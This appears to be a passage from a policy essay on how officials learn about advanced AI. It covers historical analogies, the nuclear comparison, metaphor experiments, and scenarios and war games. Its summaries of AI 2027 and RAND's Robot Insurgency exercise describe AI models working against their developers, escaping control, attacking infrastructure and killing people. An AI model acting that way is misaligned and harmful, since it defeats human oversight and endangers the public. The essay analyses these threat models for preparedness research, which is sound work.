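George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected in October 1964 that the Korean and Vietnam wars were quite different. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to defend and an enemy army that had openly crossed a border. It had none of these in South Vietnam. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better comparison, but his colleagues did not believe that the United States would fail as France had. Khong found that officials tended to fit new information into the analogy they already held and to discount what did not fit.

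Khong points out that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in secret memoranda and meetings as in public. That makes it hard to dismiss the analogies as public relations for decisions made on other grounds. But officials also have to persuade one another, so private use doesn't settle whether the analogies shaped the decisions.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught government officials at Harvard, recommended that officials first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they only presume. When an analogy comes to mind, officials should then list the likenesses and differences in two columns. They discussed the American influenza vaccinations of 1976, when officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. One useful difference to list would have been that doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often killed influenza patients.

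### AI and nuclear weapons in two columns

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) made such a list for AI and nuclear weapons and concluded that the differences mattered more. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) thinks the most important difference is how fast AI spreads. The table draws on both and on the literature Hatz reviewed.

| Feature | Likenesses | Differences | Why it matters |
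|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Both need scarce physical inputs: uranium or plutonium for a bomb, advanced chips for a large AI model | Chips give off no radiation, and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy | Inspectors might count chips but would struggle to find a stolen model |
| Private developers | Great powers compete over both | Governments controlled early nuclear work, while companies build most advanced AI | Governments that sign a treaty must also make companies obey it |
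| Dual use | Both have peaceful and harmful uses | A model that helps chemists to design a medicine may also help someone to design a poison | A ban on the harmful use may also block the useful one |
| Speed of spread | Knowledge of both crossed borders despite secrecy | A bomb programme takes years and large factories, while people can download a released model at once | Governments cannot recall a model after its release |
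| Agreement on the danger | Scientists have warned of catastrophe from both | Hiroshima showed everyone what a bomb could do, while AI has not caused mass deaths | Some governments may see nothing that needs controlling |

How much a difference matters depends on the decision. The row on private developers hardly matters for judging how bad the worst outcome could be, but it does matter for drafting an inspection treaty.

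Some of the entries are also open to dispute. Klyman and Piliero argue that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work, because making a bomb requires steps that a power station does not need. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees. She points out that in most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, governments disputed where the line was. They had drawn it through long political and technical negotiation, adopting the rules that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. If she is right, the lack of a clear line for AI today may only mean that nobody has negotiated one yet.

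Röhrlich also doubts that Hiroshima simply convinced world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several of the people involved thought they could not stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. Critics who call AI policy disorderly compared with the nuclear rules of later decades are therefore judging its early years against a much later stage of nuclear policy.

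Detectability may change too. Hatz describes a study by Mauricio Baker which argues that governments could make verifying AI agreements about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods and institutions in advance.

### Fifty-five analogies

People compare AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by what they describe: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity) or what its side effects are (a pollutant, a cause of global catastrophe).

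Each analogy makes some policies seem natural. Calling AI a product suggests that governments should test it before sale, while calling it a weapon suggests that they should worry about who gets it. People who call AI a mirror of humanity may blame a biased system more on society than on the company that built it.

Maas gives several cases in which he thinks the choice of analogy affected internet policy. For more than a decade, the US military described computer networks as "cyberspace", another domain of war beside land, sea, air and space. This gave the armed forces a larger role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American courts ruling on censorship treated search engines much like newspaper editorials.

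The analogy courts choose for a chatbot may affect whether its maker is liable for what it says. A 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts compare a chatbot to a search engine, its maker might share some of that protection, but if they compare it to an author, the maker could be liable for every false and damaging statement it produces. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

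People debating whether developers should publish powerful models also rely on analogies. Some compare AI research to open science, in which researchers share their findings. Others compare it to computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders repair it. The Institute for Law & AI survey warns that the second comparison may fail because a society cannot repair its weaknesses as quickly as a programmer can repair software. If a model makes fraud much easier, for instance, there is no quick way to protect every potential victim.

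These cases show that certain analogies and policies appeared together, but not always that the analogy came first. The US military may have wanted a larger role in cyber security anyway and found the word "cyberspace" convenient. Khong could check secret papers to see whether an analogy had shaped a decision, while most studies of technology policy rely on public arguments.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, believe that governments have fallen into an "analogy trap". They argue that the European Union's AI Act borrows heavily from product safety law, so regulators look mainly at particular uses of AI, after companies have made the important design choices. This is a serious weakness if a model can be dangerous inside the laboratory that trains it. Their own remedy replaces the product analogy with another, treating some AI systems as a fourth power in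 society, alongside people, the state and businesses, to be restrained by checks and balances like those of a constitution.

People probably cannot do without analogies, and Maas does not recommend trying. He suggests asking what a comparison brings out, what it hides, which other comparisons someone could have used and what each would imply for regulation. Sometimes a comparison also depends on facts that can be checked. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures, while others compared them to an inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. Experts can investigate whether a model contains copies.

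### Can an analogy help when the likeness is weak?

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even though AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for works in English that drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to advise on AI. She kept 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Writers on domestic regulation were fairly optimistic, perhaps because they wanted to adapt working practices such as incident reporting. Writers on international institutions often discussed an "IAEA for AI", but most stressed its limits.

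Hatz found that scholars used the analogy in three ways that did not require a close likeness. First, they borrowed ideas for analysing rivalry and adapted them where conditions differed. One group combined theories of arms races and patent races and found that investment in safety could increase the danger, because developers who felt safer might release immature systems sooner. Second, scholars looked for mistakes to avoid, and could learn from differences between the technologies as well as similarities. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for solid materials, so an agency modelled on it would probably do worse with software. Third, they cited 1940s proposals for international control of atomic energy to show that serious people had once considered equally radical ideas.

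This is a convincing account of how scholars use the analogy, but it doesn't show that officials use it well. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely. People who think the analogy worthless rarely write detailed studies of it, so her sample probably favours those who found it useful. A scholar who spends a year studying a treaty will also notice differences that a minister won't when someone calls for "a Manhattan Project for AI" in a meeting.

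Klyman and Piliero reply that the nuclear analogy leads governments to try to restrict access to AI, which will fail because so many companies and countries can build it. They would rather limit what states do with AI. Their models include the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves. They still want the United States and China to talk as the Cold War superpowers did and to share safety technology like the electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

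*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that comparing AI to nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, meaning the uncertain chain of climatic and social disruption that might follow a nuclear war. This comparison may help officials notice damage that builds up gradually, which they might overlook if they expect one sudden explosion. But it could also mislead them into expecting only gradual damage and missing a sudden loss of control.

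Makrehchi recommends using several analogies together: nuclear technology for the worst risks, the Industrial Revolution for work and wealth, and earlier computing for how people adopt AI. This makes it harder to judge every question about AI by a single comparison, though an official can still pick whichever analogy supports a policy already chosen.

### From mutual assured destruction to mutual assured AI malfunction

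The most ambitious attempt to apply a nuclear idea to AI is "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dan Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They adapted it from mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither can protect itself, and both know this, so neither attacks.

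In their version, each great power can sabotage the others' AI projects, by means ranging from covert hacking to bombing data centres, and none can fully protect its own. A state that tried to build superintelligence alone to dominate the others should therefore expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try.

Mutual assured AI malfunction resembles mutual assured destruction but depends on different conditions. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so it can wait. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, it threatens to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, and it may be too late to act once the rival has one. A nervous government therefore has a reason to strike early and on weak evidence. This resembles Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor more than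 nuclear deterrence, and some historians think that raid made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb in secret.

It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch, though Petrov's false alarm shows that they can be badly wrong. Nobody knows what a project on the verge of superintelligence would look like from outside. A large training run might produce an ordinary commercial model, and the decisive advance might be a better method that requires no new facilities.

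Wohlstetter's step-by-step test of whether bombers could retaliate can also be applied to sabotage. Saboteurs would have to find the project, recognise how close it was, get past its defences and do enough damage that the rival could not just restart from a copy of the model stored elsewhere. Each government would also have good reason to hide and harden its own data centres, whereas cities are hard to hide, which helped keep mutual assured destruction stable.

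The threat works only if governments share an understanding of superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not risk a war to stop it, and its rival, knowing this, will not feel deterred. Each government would also have to control its companies, because one of them might start the project that provokes an attack.

Defenders of the idea can answer that deterrence has never required certainty. A company may hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a data centre that a foreign power might disable, and even a delay could give governments time to negotiate. States do sabotage one another's strategic programmes. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. But Iran went on enriching uranium, so sabotage may delay a programme without deterring the state that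 runs it.

Hatz also cites Seth Baum and colleagues, who drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. They suggest that states could protect essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it, so that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully. The first group would instead rely on the vulnerability of data centres for deterrence. Hatz is right that nuclear theory makes the dispute clearer, because we can say exactly which conditions each proposal needs. But we also need evidence about AI to judge which proposal is right.

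### Experiments on wording

Khong and Maas studied analogies in real decisions, where many other things were happening at once, but experiments can isolate the effect of words. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most of the second group still preferred law enforcement.

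Experiments on AI have found similarly small effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could solve many of the world's problems, others read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that it could end humanity, and the rest read both or neither. On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, the first group averaged 2.59 and the Pandora's box group 2.41, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither group differed clearly from people who read neither sentence.

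Pictures alone had no clear effect on support, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box sentence and saw menacing film robots, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw images of Alexa and Siri. In a separate experiment with university students, Obozintsev found that an article with both a hopeful message and a Pandora's box message made readers feel more positive about AI but had no other clear effect on their opinions.

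In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "makes decisions", changes how people see it. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, 718 of whom read seven or eight pages explaining either chatbots or recommendation systems, in human or more mechanical language. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two kinds of language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The experiment took less than an hour, so it can't measure the effect of years of exposure, and critics of human-like language may still be right about that.

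The remaining 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, including a passage that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. It was inconclusive whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI. The result on safety testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, always in the same order. The articles also contained many other arguments, so no one can tell how much the nuclear comparison contributed.

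Field's much shorter texts had no clear effect on machine learning researchers. Members of the public may be easier to persuade than specialists, or several pages may persuade better than one.

Another way to study analogies is to ask people for their own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 usable metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10 per cent of people compared AI to a tool, 10 per cent to a brain, 9 per cent to a search engine and 8 per cent to an assistant. Only 1 per cent chose a god and 0.5 per cent a thief. Over the period, people compared AI less often to a computer and more often to a teacher or a friend, and their metaphors became warmer and more human.

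Cheng and colleagues asked people for the best metaphor for how AI works, and none of the 20 most common kinds was a weapon or an arms race. This may mean that the public and security experts picture AI quite differently, but the question was not about rivalry between countries. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine might still compare the rivalry between the United States and China to the Cold War.

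Plain definitions may be as useful as metaphors for teaching basic facts. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reported that, in a pilot survey of 250 people, reading a definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data improved people's answers about what AI is and does. But participants answered soon after reading the definition, so they may only have been repeating it. FrameWorks also ran three larger experiments with 7,867 adults, but these used messages about bias in AI and have little bearing on whether people understand rivalry or control.

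Apart from Field's, these experiments on AI used members of the public or students, and none tested an analogy on officials. Officials may be harder to influence because they already have firm views and advisers who disagree, or easier because they hear the same comparison for months from colleagues they trust. Khong's archival research suggests that analogies can matter a great deal in government, but historians cannot test what officials would have decided in 1965 without the Korean War as a comparison.

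Researchers could test this by giving legislative staff the same report of a large Chinese training run. The report would compare the run to the Manhattan Project for some staff and to the building of a power grid for others. Researchers would then ask what China was likely to do next and what more the staff would want to know. Half of each group could first write out Neustadt and May's two columns. If the analogy changed their answers less than it changed the other half's, the exercise would have worked.

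## What do scenarios and simulated crises teach officials?

Officials who cannot find a good analogy for advanced AI can try to imagine its future directly, through forecasts, scenarios or tabletop exercises. A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is, which people can later check against what happened. A scenario is a detailed, consistent story of how events might unfold, and its authors may think it unlikely. In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in such a story and discuss what to do as a facilitator describes how the crisis develops.

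A health minister needs a forecast to decide how much vaccine to buy, but an exercise may be a better way to find out whether two ministries would give hospitals contradictory orders. Scenarios help people notice possibilities that nobody has planned for. Their advocates usually cite the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which used them before the 1973 oil crisis and came through it better than its competitors. Companies that prepared carefully for the wrong crisis are rarely written about, so Shell's success may not show how well scenarios usually work.

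### "AI 2027"

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is "AI 2027", which a small American group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He and his four co-authors described the events of the first few months, worked out what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

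In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain has a model that is far better at AI research than its staff, who find evidence that it is working against them. A committee must decide whether to keep using the model, knowing that China is only months behind. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, both countries lose control of their AI systems, and the systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

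AI 2027 was partly a forecast, as its title suggests, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published estimates of when AI would automate programming. But by the time the story appeared, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was a better middle estimate than 2027, and some of his co-authors expected the key advances even later.

The story soon reached the American vice president, JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later the newspaper released Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview recorded in Rome. Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved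 to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

This answer shows some strategic understanding, since Vance considered what China would do. But it assumes that China would control its own AI, and in the worse ending of "AI 2027" neither government controls anything. It is also hard to say what Vance learned from the paper. He had already told a summit in Paris that February, before it appeared, that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

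Readers of the interview disagreed about how well Vance understood AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #117*, welcomed the interview as a sign that Vance was thinking about AI "for real". Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* found him too abstract about jobs. Vance had said that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented, but Slow Boring noted that their number had fallen by about half since peaking in 2007.

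People who wanted a pause were divided too. Some complained that "AI 2027" had taught Vance to see a pause as a way of losing to China. Others answered that officials in Washington had seen technology as a competition with China for a decade, and that it was remarkable for a vice president to discuss a pause at all.

### Why detail persuades

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, objected that "AI 2027" reads like a thriller and that its ending depends on many uncertain steps, so readers should multiply the probabilities of those steps to judge how likely it is.

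Psychologists have good evidence that adding detail to a scenario can make people think it more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. The participants forecast for a living, so expertise is unlikely to protect officials from the same error.

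A very unlikely scenario can describe a kind of event that is much more likely. If there are ten ways in which companies might build superintelligence by 2030, only one of which can happen, and each has a 3 per cent chance, then a story about any one of them will probably be wrong, but the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 30 per cent. Readers of "AI 2027" should therefore ask which steps its ending depends on. It depends on the assumption that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, but not on the Chinese theft.

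A physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal examined that part in June 2025 by testing the authors' model of when AI would automate programming. One version of the model gave dates only a few years away even when titotal entered an absurdly low figure for what AI could already do. The early dates came mostly from the curve the authors had chosen and depended little on the data. An official who read only the story could not have found this fault. Lifland, one of the authors, accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model.

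### Inside the Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The exercise about loss of control is called the Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of it, held over two months beginning in spring 2025.

Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players took the roles of senior officials who advise the American president on national security, such as the secretaries of state and defence, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume the world had otherwise hardly changed.

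The session began with a briefing that a cyberattack had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players could question the expert who gave the briefing, and then they discussed what to recommend to the president.

In every session the players tried to work out who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had attacked, they would regard it as an act of war and want to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists had, they would want China in a broad coalition. If an AI had escaped control, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks, which they could hardly request while mobilising against it in the Taiwan Strait. Some players therefore looked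 for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

The players also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which those were, whether the government could switch them off, or which companies it would have to call. When they asked which infrastructure to disconnect first, the best answer they could find was the government's existing list of critical sectors.

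For the second half, the facilitator moved the story forward a week. Investigators had established that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had taken over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, so nobody knew their goals.

Players in all four sessions now agreed that the United States had to work with other countries, including China, and that a private channel to Beijing on this danger should already have existed. They all wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In one session, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would need to coordinate anything.

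The players could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence, while others thought frightened people would wreck equipment the country needed. In every session, at least some players also argued that research had to continue during the attack because the country would need more AI to defend itself against AI.

Smith and colleagues treat the results mainly as a list of things the government lacks, and the results are useful for that purpose. An official who has spent an hour trying to shut down infected robots knows that somebody must find out in advance who can shut them down. The sessions are weaker evidence about how a government would behave, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior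 analysts.

The players also had no opponent. Nobody played the Chinese government, and RAND had written the second half in advance, so the agents spread regardless of what the players had decided in the first. The facilitator announced that a loss of control had happened, so a player who thought this was impossible could not learn much about whether it was.

### Other crises, other officials

Rich Girven of RAND reported that in its first year of running these exercises, RAND held 52 sessions across nine scenarios, taking up more than 1,400 hours of players' time. He wrote that the exercises were meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events, and promised reports on more of the scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise.

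Two of the published reports concern biological weapons and the race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the largest set of sessions, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which players responded to a Chinese crash programme to build AGI and then to an American company that claimed to have built it already.

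RAND's European branch used the method abroad, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a cabinet.

| Exercise | Sessions and players | The crisis | What the discussion turned on |
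|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 players | AI agents attack infrastructure and spread worldwide | Who carried out the attack |
| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 players | A virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and others race to build similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them |
| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | China spends $200 billion on reaching AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have it | Whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage |
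| Germany, Netherlands, France | 3 sessions, 15 to 20 officials each | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a similar model appears that anyone can download | When a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis |

The difficulty for officials in the European crisis, which involved no great-power rival, was that their own government had funded and publicly backed the company whose model the criminals were using. Restricting the model meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset, and the officials had only the company's own account of how dangerous it was. They lost time debating whether they faced an emergency, and afterwards wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as one. In the second half, which involved a downloadable model, they had no company to put pressure on.

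American players in Two Moonshots and the Europeans both wanted their governments to be able to judge an AI system without relying on its developer, and players in the Robot Insurgency asked for something similar. The need may well be real, but RAND had given all these players technical claims they couldn't check, so they were bound to ask for a way to check them. Players in Viral Uplift faced a pandemic, and their first priority was better disease surveillance.

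Two Moonshots comes closest to testing strategic understanding, but its players did not reach agreement. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI work or hindering China's. Those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures, even if these meant bypassing normal government procedures. The exercise showed which beliefs led to which policies, but it is much less clear that two hours of discussion changed any of those beliefs.

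### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players face opponents. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford developed it from a role-play they first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) lists its aims as exploring plausible futures, teaching people, raising awareness and finding gaps in research. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the game's three main facilitators looked back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

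Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and they can keep some choices secret. They move along a chart of possible inventions towards AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine. When a team develops such AI, a roll of the dice usually helps decide whether it is safe.

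According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the companies nearly always raced one another. They told governments that safety was essential but often neglected it. Governments usually sided with their own country's companies. Nearly everyone spied, and stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. When one side seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it, much as the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction would predict. Teams that tried to negotiate in the last few minutes seldom found terms that satisfied both governments, and some broke the agreements they did reach. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, and the best chance came from building trust early and agreeing on strict verification.

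Some of these patterns came from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpaced governments in most games, but they designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. Although the players could have acted early and mostly did not, the result does not show how fast real companies or governments would move. Players may also have broken agreements partly because they knew the game was nearly over and had little to lose by cheating, whereas a real government usually has to live with its rival afterwards. But a government that believed superintelligence was weeks away might reason as the players did.

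Few of the players held the positions the game depicts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list groups from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. They list no government category, although three groups fall under "other". They ran five more games at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually worried about AI. American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other party.

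The paper describes only the facilitators' changes of mind in any detail. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western countries. That is close to complex learning, since it involves reconsidering whether winning should be the goal. As they point out, the facilitators also invented the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

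### The Canadian workshop

The Canadian government used scenarios without role-play. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. The participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. They received a background paper beforehand.

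The organisers built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve, whether people could control it, and how many developers would be near the frontier. In the mildest scenario, AI in 2030 was barely more capable than in 2025. In another, AI was more advanced and mostly under its users' control, but society had become dangerously dependent on it. The other three involved superintelligence. In one, several rivals each controlled a superintelligence, in another a single actor controlled the only one, and in the last nobody controlled it.

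This format can teach an official to consider dangers besides loss of control. A country that worries only about uncontrollable AI might overlook the risk of one government or company completely controlling a superintelligence, and a policy that prevents either outcome could make the other more likely. Participants in the Robot Insurgency faced only one future, so they had no reason to consider such trade-offs.

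Cass-Beggs and da Mota asked readers to set aside how likely each scenario was and consider "What if they occurred?" That is a reasonable way to think about neglected dangers, but a government can't use it to decide how much money to spend on each. Their main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years, which was nearly the premise the workshop had started from. The report also recommends that no country develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. It notes that its contents do not necessarily reflect every participant's views, so readers can't tell how many of the intelligence officials left Ottawa agreeing with its conclusions.

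### What war games can predict

Armed forces have learned this way for much longer. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said after the Second World War that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. But if officers play a war in hundreds of ways, some games will resemble what happens, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

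The people who run a game can also overrule a result instead of learning from it. When the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway in 1942, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who ran the game, reduced the damage in the ruling. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the battle a few weeks later.

Kesten Green, a New Zealand forecasting researcher, has produced some of the best evidence that role-play can predict decisions. In experiments published in 2002 and 2005, he gave people descriptions of real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water, and disguised the identities where necessary. People who only thought about a conflict picked the actual outcome from a short list about a third of the time, little better than chance, and game theory experts did hardly better.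 Groups of students who acted out the roles were right about 60 per cent of the time.

Green's result is encouraging for exercises about bargaining between people. It has less bearing on the Robot Insurgency, because the main uncertainty there is what an AI would do, and participants can't learn that by playing officials. AI agents broke into companies' computers in 2026, but this doesn't confirm what RAND's designers assumed about robots and factories.

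The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials in the Cold War, also valued them because someone playing the other side can think of some of the things a player would miss. He observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In this respect, Intelligence Rising has an advantage over the two-hour RAND sessions, where all the players belong to one government and the surprises come from a script.

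### What would show that officials had learned something

War games may also teach people without predicting anything, and education researchers have tested whether simulations do this. In 2011 Traci Sitzmann combined 65 studies of computer simulation games in training. On average, people trained with the games scored 11 per cent higher on factual knowledge than comparison groups, and were 20 per cent more confident that they could do the task. The games had no such advantage over other kinds of active teaching, such as working through problems. In 2010 Chad Raymond found no clear difference in exam results between international relations students who had taken part in a role-play and those who had not.

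This research is a reason to doubt players who say an exercise taught them a great deal, since confidence can rise faster than knowledge. It also suggests that a good seminar might teach officials as much as a simulated crisis. But the studies mostly tested students and trainees, and a cabinet official who discovers during an exercise that nobody in the room can order a shutdown may remember it better than a student remembers a lesson.

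There is hardly any comparable evidence for the AI exercises. Smith and colleagues describe no comparison group and no test of the players' knowledge before and after the Robot Insurgency. The closest they came was to ask players at the end to reconsider their first decisions. RAND chose whom to invite, partly from people who had shown an interest in AI, and its own analysts took the notes and wrote the report. Some of the money came from donors who also support work on catastrophic AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, although RAND states that donors don't influence its findings. None of this is improper, and RAND didn't need to test the players, since it wanted to find gaps in preparation. But people who cite the sessions as proof that officials now understand the danger are using them as evidence of something they weren't designed to test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues,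 whose game was meant to teach, referred in 2024 to a separate, forthcoming evaluation of participants by Lara Mani and others.

A convincing study would randomly assign officials who had all agreed to take part. Some would play the exercise, some would spend the same two hours in a seminar on the same facts, some would read a written scenario, and the rest would wait and play later. Before the session, just after it and six months later, everyone would write advice on an unfamiliar problem, such as a report that a Chinese laboratory had lost track of a model. Graders who did not know which group an official was in would check whether the official had considered the rival's likely response, proposed a workable way to verify any agreement, and identified evidence that would change the advice. The researchers would ask separately how likely the officials thought a catastrophe was, to avoid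 mistaking increased fear for learning.

Half the exercise groups should play a version in which the culprit turns out to be a criminal gang using AI that it fully controls. If players later blamed an unfamiliar attack on the culprit from their own version, they would have memorized the script. If both groups asked for evidence before choosing a response, they would have learned something useful in a real crisis.

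Such a study is feasible. To detect a gain of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, researchers usually need about 64 people in each group. Players in the same session influence one another, which might roughly double that number to about 130 people per group, or 11 sessions of 12. Four groups would need about 44 sessions, and RAND ran 52 in its first year. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues have already shown that experienced players will accept random assignment. In a war game with several hundred players, published in 2023, they randomly varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Following up with the officials would be harder, because many would have changed jobs within six months. The researchers should follow them anyway, and also test their successors to find out whether the players had passed on anything they learned.

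## How do lawmakers and officials learn about advanced AI?

Most lawmakers learn about advanced AI in passing, from an aide's memo, a lobbyist's visit, five minutes with a witness at a hearing, or a colleague who has read more than they have. Few will ever take part in a simulated AI crisis. Nearly everyone who sets out to teach them about AI also wants something from them.

### Who does the teaching

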